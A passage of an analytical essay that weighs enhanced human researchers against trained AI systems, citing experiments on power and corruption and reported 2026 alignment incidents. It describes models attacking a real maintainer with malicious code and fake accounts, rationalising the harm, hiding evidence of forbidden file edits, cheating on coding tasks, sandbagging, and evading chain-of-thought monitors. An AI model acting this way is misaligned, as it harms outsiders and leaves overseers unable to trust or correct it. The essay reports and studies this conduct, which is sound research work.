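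People can also live with disagreement. In the next essay in the series, Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding citizens who spend all their spare money on paperclips and stack them in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Carlsmith distinguishes the fear that someone with different values will kill or rob us from the fear that they will fill the future with things we find worthless. Most people have strong norms against killing and robbing, whatever else they value.

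Yudkowsky thinks nice people give other people's wishes some weight for their own sake. He once asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens, and accepted that Fridman wouldn't slaughter them to get out, even though he could. Niceness of this kind is a good answer to the fragility argument, because an enhanced researcher who partly wants other people to get what they want can serve them well without sharing their tastes. It also favors humans over AI, because Yudkowsky thinks niceness is unique to humans, or at least to evolved creatures.

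But kind people can still disagree about who should own what. People already disagree about taxes and about how much control parents should have over their children, and nobody knows how to divide up other galaxies. Some sincere moral views also leave little room for compromise. For example, a strict utilitarian with enough power might decide that human bodies are an inefficient use of matter.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says nobody has a list of well-defined mathematical problems whose solution would lead to a safe superintelligence. He thinks finding a way there takes taste, judgment and an understanding of the whole strategic situation. This makes it harder to believe that the researchers could solve a technical problem and report honestly what they found, without having to steer the future. If that were their whole job, their views on luck or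 family would hardly matter.

Someone would also have to choose the system's goal, and perhaps only the researchers could tell whether the system had that goal. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had little say in its use, partly because they had no bombers to deliver it, but the builders of a superintelligence might be able to use it without relying on anyone else's equipment.

### Does decency depend on the chance of getting caught?

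Byrnes argues both sides of the question of whether good conduct can survive a great imbalance of power. He is writing about AI systems with human-like social drives, but most of the argument applies equally to people.

His pessimist says that people behave well largely because they want others to admire them. This works among people of similar power because they have some chance of catching and shaming one another. But as a person becomes more capable, she can think of lies that nobody could realistically discover. The wish for admiration could also become dangerous, since someone with enough power might find it easier to manipulate people into adoring her than to deserve their adoration.

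His optimist replies that people also take pride in their own virtues. Someone who wants to live up to a cartoon hero has no reason to brainwash the hero, who doesn't exist. This pride is very different from caution, because a person who is honest only for fear of exposure will stop being honest once she has a safe plan. Until then, she may look exactly like someone who is honest out of pride.

The pessimist answers that even pride depends on occasional contact with people who can object, and that people tend to start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist offers the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is an awkward example because his government held one opponent, Chia Thye Poh, without trial for more than 22 years, and because, as the optimist admits,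 Lee didn't have absolute power.

It is also unclear how a powerful person should keep learning right from wrong. If she keeps adjusting her standards to other people's reactions, she may learn from flatterers or from people she has already persuaded. If she stops, she will apply old lessons to technologies and situations that nobody had in mind when she learned them. Byrnes describes this dilemma for AI systems and has no solution, but human rulers face a version of it too.

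Norms can also shift without anyone deciding to break them. Suppose a team promises to consult the public. It might start with a vote, switch to a survey because a survey is quicker, and end up relying on its own predictions of what people would say. Byrnes's optimist thinks that anyone who cared about the promise and could plan ahead would notice the pattern and object. If enhanced researchers want to notice such a shift, they should be better at catching it than a society drifting with nobody in charge.

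Byrnes tentatively concludes that some people's virtue would survive extreme imbalances of power, but "it's not automatic". He thinks whether it survives depends on where their pride comes from, and he trusts honesty that comes from hating confusion more than honesty learned to win approval.

This suggests looking for researchers who would want to understand things even if nobody were watching. But someone who loved the truth could still lack restraint, and might openly explain what she was about to do to everyone else. Changing the method of enhancement wouldn't remove the problem either. Byrnes thinks brain emulations would raise some of the same worries about unequal power.

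### Greedy leaders in the laboratory

Many experiments on power have asked people to recall a time when they had power, or to play a manager. Participants can often guess how the researchers expect them to behave. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people control over real money (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015).

In their first study, they randomly assigned 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders, with one or three followers each. Leaders chose anonymously how to divide the money. They could leave the default split, give up a little to help their followers, or make a greedy choice that gained them about $2.80 and cost their followers about $3.35 in total. Some leaders also had a fourth option that tripled both amounts. The table shows the predicted share of leaders who chose greedily.

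| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

A purely selfish leader would have chosen greedily in every condition. In the weakest position, 61% of leaders declined money they could have taken anonymously, which supports Byrnes's optimist. In the strongest position, only 22% declined.

The second study followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Beforehand, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the greedy option. The researchers told everyone the result. They then gave 72 of the leaders two more followers after round five and the more lucrative option after round ten. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the greedy option, 81% of those with extra power chose it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those without extra power.

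Leaders who scored higher on a personality measure of honesty were less greedy at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. Some earlier studies had found that people with a weaker moral identity, or less concern for others, became more selfish when they got power. With a sample of 168, the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. Still, the result is a reason for caution in any project that plans to rely on choosing honest people.

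It's unclear how much of this was due to power. The fourth option gave leaders more discretion, but it also offered them three times as much money. With three followers, each one lost only a third as much, so a greedy choice may have felt less cruel. In the second study, having more followers raised the predicted chance of choosing greedily in all five rounds only from 20% to 25%, and then adding the lucrative option raised it to 39%.

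Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, reused the design with 445 students, 177 of them leaders. Leaders with more options again made more self-interested choices. Having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less principled, but the evidence that this affected their behavior was only suggestive. So the effect of having more options has replicated better than the effect of having more followers.

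Bendahan and colleagues also found that power had the strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) took up this idea and proposed that power makes such people more narcissistic, while noting that not everyone misuses power. But in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men testosterone or a placebo. They found no detectable effect on how much the men gave away in a similar game, with an average difference of about 4 cents out of $10. They tested a brief rise in testosterone, not a person's usual level, and gave nobody extra power. The original finding could therefore still be true, but it would be a poor basis for screening researchers.

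Research on power has a mixed record more generally. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, cites a finding that standing in a dominant pose raises testosterone. A larger study failed to reproduce that result, and one of the original researchers has said she no longer believes in the effect. According to *Cheating at the Top*, a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. If so, part of power's apparent effect comes from the kind of people who seek it, and a project should be wary of anyone who badly wants to lead it.

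Giurge and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, a 2008 experiment in which more power made people more selfish, but less so when the other person was completely powerless. People may feel responsible for someone who can't defend himself. If that feeling held at larger scales, the most extreme imbalances of power might not lead to the most selfish behavior.

In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) showed 140 people either a film meant to arouse a desire for power or a nature documentary, then asked them to share money with a girl in need. Whether the power film made people more generous depended on whether the experimenter could see the gift.

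### From a few dollars to the future

In these games, the leaders were students, the harm was a few dollars, and the games lasted a few hours at most. Someone who would take $8 from strangers might never consider hurting them, so the results don't imply that 78% of people would seize the world if they could. But the possible gain from controlling a superintelligence is enormous, and a researcher could tell herself that she was taking control for everyone's good, an excuse nobody in the experiments had. The games were also too short to show how 20 years of power changes a person.

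Historical cases provide longer tests, though much messier ones. King Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional monarch at home, where parliament limited his power. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession. His agents there took hostages and forced people to collect rubber, and the death toll may have been in the millions. He had the same brain in both countries, but he had far more power in the Congo. He and many other Europeans also cared much less about Africans than about Belgians, so power wasn't the only difference. Still, the limits on his power protected Belgians regardless of how much he cared about them.

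### A chosen team or a cleverer public

Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on visibly altruistic people in a well-designed institution. Such an institution can help even if it doesn't make anyone more virtuous. In the first Swiss study, leaders were less greedy when the most lucrative option was unavailable. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that organizations should limit their leaders' discretion, and suggest that doing so may be worthwhile even if it slows decisions.

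Splitting up power helps even more. Suppose a project has 100 researchers, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to seize control. If any one could do it alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 63%. If it took ten working together, the chance that at least ten are willing is about one in 13 million.

This assumes that the researchers decide independently. Members of a team who have trained together for years and mostly admire one another might not. A single persuasive argument could convince 60 of them in an afternoon. They might be told, for example, that a rival is about to build something deadly and only they can stop it, and the kindest might be the first to agree. Byrnes himself expects that protecting the world from a rogue superintelligence will take some drastic and unpalatable action, so a decent person could reach that conclusion without wanting power.

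A chosen team is useful only if people's values vary enough to make selection worthwhile and the selectors can recognize good values. The team must then stay within rules written by people less intelligent than its members. Any moral blind spot that the selectors share with the team will go unchallenged.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that societies usually work by having a strong moral majority restrain the people who deviate from it. He wants enhancement to be widely available so that the majority becomes more capable too, and he thinks it might also form better moral opinions. He suspects that very bright children who have few equals are drawn to ambitious projects they can pursue without anyone's permission. If they had many equals, they might prefer to work with other people.

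He also thinks extra intelligence helps people do good more than it helps them do harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. This is true, but if a dangerous AI system is easier to build than a safe one, a cleverer population may build the dangerous one first. The majority also has to stop every deviant group that tries to build one, because a single success is enough to cause the harm.

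Benson-Tilsen's plan also requires the majority's moral views to be right. He concedes that majorities restrain deviants "sometimes for better and sometimes for worse". In London in 1750, the deviants included the few people who condemned slavery. Majorities in different countries also disagree, so it isn't clear which should restrain an international team. The plan works best if most people share roughly the same decent values and dangerous exceptions are rare. It has an advantage over choosing a team, because it doesn't require everyone to be trustworthy or anyone to identify the people who are.

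Its most serious weakness is timing. Even if every baby born from tomorrow on were enhanced, there would be no enhanced adults for 18 years. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen notes that regulating AI depends on legwork and on people having time to understand the danger, and that most people alive today wouldn't become much more intelligent. He compares regulating AI to policing tax evasion and media piracy, where enforcement can fail once evaders get too far ahead. Unenhanced people might also feel so powerless that they stop trying to influence enhanced people.

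The first enhanced researchers would start work while nearly everyone able to restrain them was still unenhanced. Waiting for an enhanced public to grow up would help, but it would also prolong the halt in AI development that the plan depends on.

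## Are the motives of trained AI systems further from ours?

Enhanced researchers who were callous, parochial or corrupted by power might still be a safer choice than an AI system that cared about nothing people care about. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system is the alternative. Their reasons are mostly theoretical, but researchers have since run experiments that bear on them.

### An actress among drunks

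Gradient training rewards what a system does, regardless of what goes on inside it. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say next. She doesn't get drunk herself, because that would make her thinking sloppy and she would confuse one drunk with another. Someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore keep her sober.

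People sometimes predict another person's anger by letting themselves feel a little angry. This works because human brains are built alike, so each of us can use our own as a model of somebody else's. A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find some other way of predicting people. They would say the same of a system trained only on the kindest things anyone has written, and they think its kindness would be a performance even if its words made them cry.

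This is a good argument against assuming that a system feels whatever it can describe. It is weaker when applied to the later rounds of training, which reward the system for playing one character, a helpful and honest assistant, in nearly every conversation. Suppose the actress played a kind nurse all day for 20 years, and somebody adjusted her brain whenever she slipped out of character. She might well become kind, since kindness wouldn't interfere with the work as drunkenness would, or she might come to love applause. Her lines would be the same either way, so we could only find out which had happened by putting her in a situation where the two motives lead to different behavior.

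### What a system could learn from people

Carlsmith thinks AI developers have an advantage that natural selection lacked. Selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it couldn't make them want to pass them on, because until recently nobody had the concept of a gene. It worked instead through drives such as hunger and lust. AI systems learn what "honest" and "helpful" mean from human writing before developers start rewarding honest and helpful behavior. Carlsmith thinks this early understanding makes honesty more likely to shape a system's motives, though a system could understand honesty without caring about it.

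He also thinks AI systems have behaved better than people who expected alien minds should have predicted. Fairly basic training has produced good conduct that carries over to somewhat unfamiliar situations. He complains that pessimists count Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023, as evidence that alignment is hard without counting the rarity of such episodes as evidence that it is easy. When systems have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly had understandable reasons, such as finishing a task. He knows of no especially worrying case of a system going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. But some of the reasoning that models write down gives him the impression of a "strange, alien mind", and he thinks their motives may well be strange underneath.

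Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, goes further in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He argues that brains and language models learn in much the same way, mostly by predicting what they will encounter next, with a small amount of reward to direct them. Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny part of it. Pope replies that the minds anyone could build fill very little of that sphere. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40. He thinks that once developers choose a learning method and training data, the resulting minds can't differ much, and most of the data comes from people.

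Yudkowsky often uses ice cream to show how training can miss its target. Evolution shaped people to like honey and cooked gazelle, and they ended up craving a dessert that didn't exist when those tastes evolved. Pope finds nothing mysterious in this, because genes built a circuit that rewards sugar and fat, and people who ate ice cream were rewarded and wanted more. Without the reward, nobody would have acquired the taste. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions, though he admits this is difficult when they don't know exactly what their reward systems favor.

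Pope's comparison barely addresses the difference that matters most to supporters of enhancement. Two learners can use the same method and still want different things because they get different rewards. On Byrnes's account, a child's rewards include her brother's relief and her father's pride. A coding system gets many of its rewards for passing tests. The image classifier also shows that a few adjustments can be enough to train a system, but not that training on human writing produces anything like a human.

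Another argument is that AI systems do lack our drives, but that this doesn't matter much. Children become greedy or jealous without being taught, but the values people would most want in a powerful agent, such as fairness to strangers, come largely from parents, laws, sermons and novels. Many of these values exist to restrain our drives. Since people pass them on in words, a language model can learn them too, perhaps without also becoming greedy.

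This explains how an AI system could learn a lot about morality. It would also pick up the blind spots in whatever it read, much as enhanced children raised in London in 1750 would have picked up their neighbors' view of slavery. It is harder to explain why a system would act on what it had learned, since a psychopath can also recite moral rules without acting on them.

### What AI systems say they value

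Researchers can easily test whether models contain accurate information about what people value. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how three language models represent countries internally with how people in 43 countries answered the World Values Survey. If a model's internal activity for Norway is more like its activity for Sweden than for Egypt, and Norwegians' survey answers are also closer to Swedes' than to Egyptians', the model has captured a real pattern in people's values. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlation between similarity in the model and similarity in survey answers was 0.28 for Gemma, 0.34 for Llama and 0.52 for Qwen. Gemma did no better than a comparison based only on whether two countries were in the same part of the world, which also gave 0.28.

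Other researchers have asked models for their own answers. Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 each survey question 1,000 times and compared the results with human answers from 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people answered like the model (a correlation of −0.70). *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis that reviews many such comparisons, describes a later test in which the default answers of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to ten questions reflected Western European values.

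By this measure, the models are hardly alien, since their answers are closer to a typical Swede's answers than a typical Pakistani's answers are. But these are only the models' default answers, and a user can ask them to answer as an Egyptian would. The models are also poor at reproducing the variety of human opinion. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that later rounds of training erase differences between cultures in the models' answers, as does further training on survey answers.

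The comparisons may also overstate how closely models match people. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answers significantly, and that earlier comparisons treated each question separately. Suppose 60% of people in a country say religion is very important to them, 60% say they pray daily, and they are nearly all the same people. A model could match both percentages while often saying that it prays daily but that religion is not very important to it, a combination few people there give.

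The more basic problem is that a questionnaire tests whether a model knows what to say. As with psychopaths, conduct is better evidence.

### Saying it is wrong and doing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left its internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious result, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs,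 the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". If it had reached that view reasonably, the incident would be evidence of a factual mistake and only weak evidence about its motives. To check this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of its work so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

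After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models they tested, all but Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. The result depends somewhat on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. Humans show such gaps too, like the ethics professors who condemned eating meat but still ate it at dinner.

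Mythos 5 also reasoned badly. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they had too little information about the model's training to be sure.

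Wanting to finish a job is a familiar human motive, and most people have bent a rule to meet a deadline. Mythos 5 looks inhuman because it seems to have given so much weight to the task and so little to the stranger. A swindler usually wants money or admiration, whereas Mythos 5 was trying to complete a practice exercise. We might expect roughly this behavior if training had rewarded completed tasks without supplying the concern for other people that limits what most humans will do to complete one.

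However, other models behave quite differently. When Anthropic replayed the task from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and its main stated reason when it did not.

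| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
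| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that doesn't attack when an attack looks impractical may still attack when one looks easy. The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that developers can change this behavior quickly. In an earlier analysis of similar incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its models over time, and suspected that changes in training were the cause.

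But the newer Claude models also suspected that they were taking an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better motives, or may be better at noticing when someone is checking. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people.

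These were all hacking exercises, and models may behave better in other work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier test by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, had four frontier models act as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It looked for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed cases, although two of the models often refused to do the work.

### How easily good conduct comes loose

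If a model's good behavior came from something like concern for people, a little unrelated training shouldn't remove it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, so the model seems to have learned from the deceit rather than the code.

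Researchers have repeated the effect with other models and other kinds of bad behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after Llama-3.3-70B was trained on risky financial advice. A human adviser who spent a month recommending reckless investments might become more cynical about her clients, but her views on everything else probably wouldn't change.

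The damage varies with the question asked and the type of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicts how well it behaves on particular questions afterward. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate people's privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such wide effects, partly because the competing explanations rest on different models and data.

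One explanation is that the model starts playing a bad person. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that was associated with villainous characters in text and largely controlled the effect. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples could restore the model's behavior. Carlsmith could welcome this, since it suggests that the models have learned a human idea of what bad people are like and that this idea shapes their behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that if training on a few thousand lines can switch a model from a kind character to a villainous one, it was only playing the kind character to begin with.

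The Llama experiment provides some evidence that the harmful training left the model's representation of honesty intact but made the model less likely to act on it. The researchers found the pattern of internal activity that went with honesty in the original model, and it still worked when they added it to the misaligned one. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method. On a separate test of honesty, the original model scored 56%, the misaligned model 46%, and the misaligned model with the added pattern at least 74%.

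Most of what today's models say and do falls within the range of human behavior, but little seems to keep them at the better end of that range. That is a better reason to prefer enhanced humans than the idea that AI systems want bizarre things. A person's values can also drift, usually over years and in bad company, but her innate drives keep working in the meantime. If she has ordinary sympathy, seeing a friend cry will still upset her after a month of unethical work. When developers change what they reward, a model has no comparable drive that we know of to counteract the change.

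### Is reliable refusal enough?

Carlsmith doubts that a safe AI system needs to care about people as a good person does. He would settle for one that follows instructions and turns down any chance to escape control. Image classifiers can be fooled by changes that no person would notice, yet they are reliable enough for many jobs. He thinks an AI system with odd motives might also be reliable enough, as long as it keeps refusing such chances in the situations it actually encounters.

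According to Carlsmith, four things determine whether an AI system goes rogue: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. Similarly, a bank clerk who could rob the vault might not do it because she likes her job, thinks theft is wrong, fears prison, and has no use for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the desire for power. They expect an AI system to have many strange wants, at least one of which it could never fully satisfy, so more power would always be useful to it. Carlsmith replies that the other three factors could still outweigh that desire, particularly if taking over would be difficult.

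The refusals Carlsmith has in mind depend on the action, not its results. A system that refuses to lie in this way would refuse even if telling one lie now would save it from telling five later. A system that follows instructions in this way would let people shut it down, even though it could follow more instructions if it kept running. A system whose goal was exactly the right future for humanity might be less cooperative, because it would have a good reason to take control and bring that future about. So Carlsmith doesn't think making a system's goals more like ours would necessarily make it safer.

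But companies also want systems that pursue goals over months or years, and a system pursuing a goal tends to work around whatever restricts it. If a manager tells an AI system to make money without lying, it may find ways to mislead customers that don't quite count as lies. Mythos 5 did something similar when it decided that the maintainer was simulated, because a rule against harming real people no longer applied. In many other runs, the possibility of harm didn't come up, and a system can't refuse to do harm if it never considers whether it is doing any. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack.

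Refusals also have to be extremely reliable. With a failure rate of 0.3%, like Mythos 5.1's, a system that faced 1,000 such temptations would have about a 95% chance of giving in at least once, assuming the same chance of giving in to each. The July attack caused no real-world harm, but giving in even once could be disastrous in a system capable of taking over.

Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make this harder, because people can't easily predict how a system with such motives will apply a rule in a new situation. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that refusal could work even in systems smarter than humans, but he calls relying on it "extremely dangerous". If people try it, he wants them to move to a safer arrangement as quickly as they can.

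## Is an enhanced human harder to check and correct than an AI?

Critics of enhancement can accept that people start out much closer to our values than AI systems do and still prefer to trust the AI. They care about whether harmful values survive, which depends on both how often they arise and how well people can find and correct them. Developers can inspect, rerun, retrain and switch off an AI system, while parents and employers can do almost none of this to a person. These critics argue that if engineers can't align a system they can inspect and restart at will, nobody should expect to align a generation of geniuses by choosing their genes. People are also known to scheme, while researchers still disagree about how much AI systems will.

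### What developers can do to an AI

AI developers know how their systems learn because they choose the training method, the rewards and most of the data. Nobody has a comparable description of how the brain learns, and a clinic choosing embryos knows even less, because it has to predict character from DNA without understanding the steps in between.

But developers can know how a system learns without knowing what it has learned. Byrnes makes this point in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply to an earlier version of the critics' argument. He thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana", whereas an airplane's designers could probably explain quickly why it tends to tip left in thin air. But dog breeders could predict a puppy's temperament from its parents' long before anyone had heard of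 genes.

Developers also control what an AI system experiences. They can keep it in a simulated environment for as long as they like, while a child finds her own friends and books and may reject what her teachers tell her. Byrnes doubts that this control would mean much with a more capable system. A physicist can work out something new about string theory just by thinking, and an AI system that could do the same might reach conclusions that weren't in its data. Simulations are also less useful if the system recognizes them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often suspected it was being tested and didn't always put the suspicion into words.

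The ability to pause and restore a system is a much clearer advantage. It allowed researchers to replay Mythos 5's attack repeatedly with different information. Nobody can do this with a person, for example by returning an embezzler to the morning before the theft to see whether he would still take the money if he knew one more fact. Replaying works because today's models mostly don't change as they work. Byrnes points out that a system that kept learning, as people do, would be slightly different after reading the morning newspaper, which would cast doubt on every earlier experiment.

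OpenAI has also paused training in practice, stopping some of it for two weeks in August 2026 and keeping its largest planned run on hold, TechSpot reports. But by then its agents had already attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other outside systems.

Direct editing is the most powerful of these tools. When a model misbehaves, developers can use gradient training to make the behavior less likely, sometimes with a larger effect than any school or prison has achieved with people. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

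A correction can also remove only the visible part of a problem. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites a user's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) would cheat on coding tasks, apologize when caught, and then cheat again in places harder to spot. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

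Finally, a developer who produces one trustworthy system can run a million copies of it. Somebody would have to assess each enhanced child's character separately, even among clones, because chance affects how brains develop. But if the developer has missed a flaw, every copy will have it. A hundred people are unlikely to share the same hidden fault, although a close-knit group might come to share a mistaken belief.

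### Slow experiments and missing remedies

A clinic that wanted to know whether a set of genetic changes makes adults less kind would have to create children with those changes and wait about 20 years. Anthropic published its safety assessment of Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and introduced Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. At that pace, a developer would get about 100 chances to correct its mistakes while the clinic waited for one result.

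Some evidence about the enhanced children would be available in less than 20 years, since teachers can already identify unusually callous seven-year-olds, but evidence about how they handled power would take much longer. No decent clinic could make repeated batches of children to find out which changes turned out badly.

Finding a problem wouldn't necessarily help, either. A project might discover that one of its recruits, a brilliant 19-year-old, has been faking concern for other people all her life and would gladly take control of a superintelligence. She would have broken no law. The project could refuse to hire her, but it couldn't lock her up, retrain her or go back to an earlier version of her, and an AI company could offer her a job the next day. If one in ten of her generation had turned out the same way, governments would have to leave them free or punish them for their characters.

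A developer that found the same fault in an AI system could shut it down, and few people would object, though perhaps more should. This is probably the critics' best point. It matters less if the recruit could do serious harm only from inside the project, because then turning her away would be enough. AI developers can also lose control. If someone steals or publishes a model's parameters, its developer can't recall or retrain those copies.

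### Reading a model's thoughts

Current AI systems usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Other AI systems can read this text and flag problems. A person's private reasoning leaves no such record, and brain scans are far from able to provide one.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes reading a model's chain of thought as one of the most valuable ways to monitor advanced AI. OpenAI says its monitor would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack, but it wasn't running at the time. Monitoring also takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

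Davies and Bearman describe three ways that written reasoning can mislead. A model may choose an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need to produce text in order to reason, even though the words don't describe that reasoning. Or it may encode a hidden message in the wording of a harmless-looking paragraph. Researchers can test for hidden messages by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse at its task, the exact words must have mattered.

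*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested several models with misleading hints and looked for cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 11.8% of those cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. When the reasoning did mention the hint, the answer left it out 55.4% of the time. So a model's written reasoning often reveals influences that its answer omits, but it doesn't reveal all of them.

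Critics add that developers can read a model's reasoning without disturbing it, whereas a person in a brain scanner knows she is in one. Reading the reasoning doesn't itself disturb the model, but the model may behave differently if it believes someone is reading. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write much shorter reasoning. Even if developers don't tell a model about a monitor, they can't stop it from guessing that there is one.

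The evidence from written reasoning is also getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. But it was also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which could explain some of the drop. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found its newest model harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning was still readable.

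If developers penalize a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Similarly, a parent who punishes a child for admitting misbehavior may teach the child to hide it.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can reveal things that the model doesn't write. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that gave itself permission to edit a file it shouldn't have been able to change. It then removed the evidence and left a note describing this as innocent tidying. Researchers found internal activity associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. An employer can't get this kind of evidence about an employee who is deleting her emails.

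It is harder to infer a motive from such readings. In another case, a pattern that researchers associated with guilt and shame became active while the model did something it wasn't supposed to do. The model may have had something like a conscience and overridden it, or it may only have recognized a situation in which people feel guilty. Anthropic was fairly confident that in these cases the model was trying to finish a user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own, but the internal readings alone couldn't have established that.

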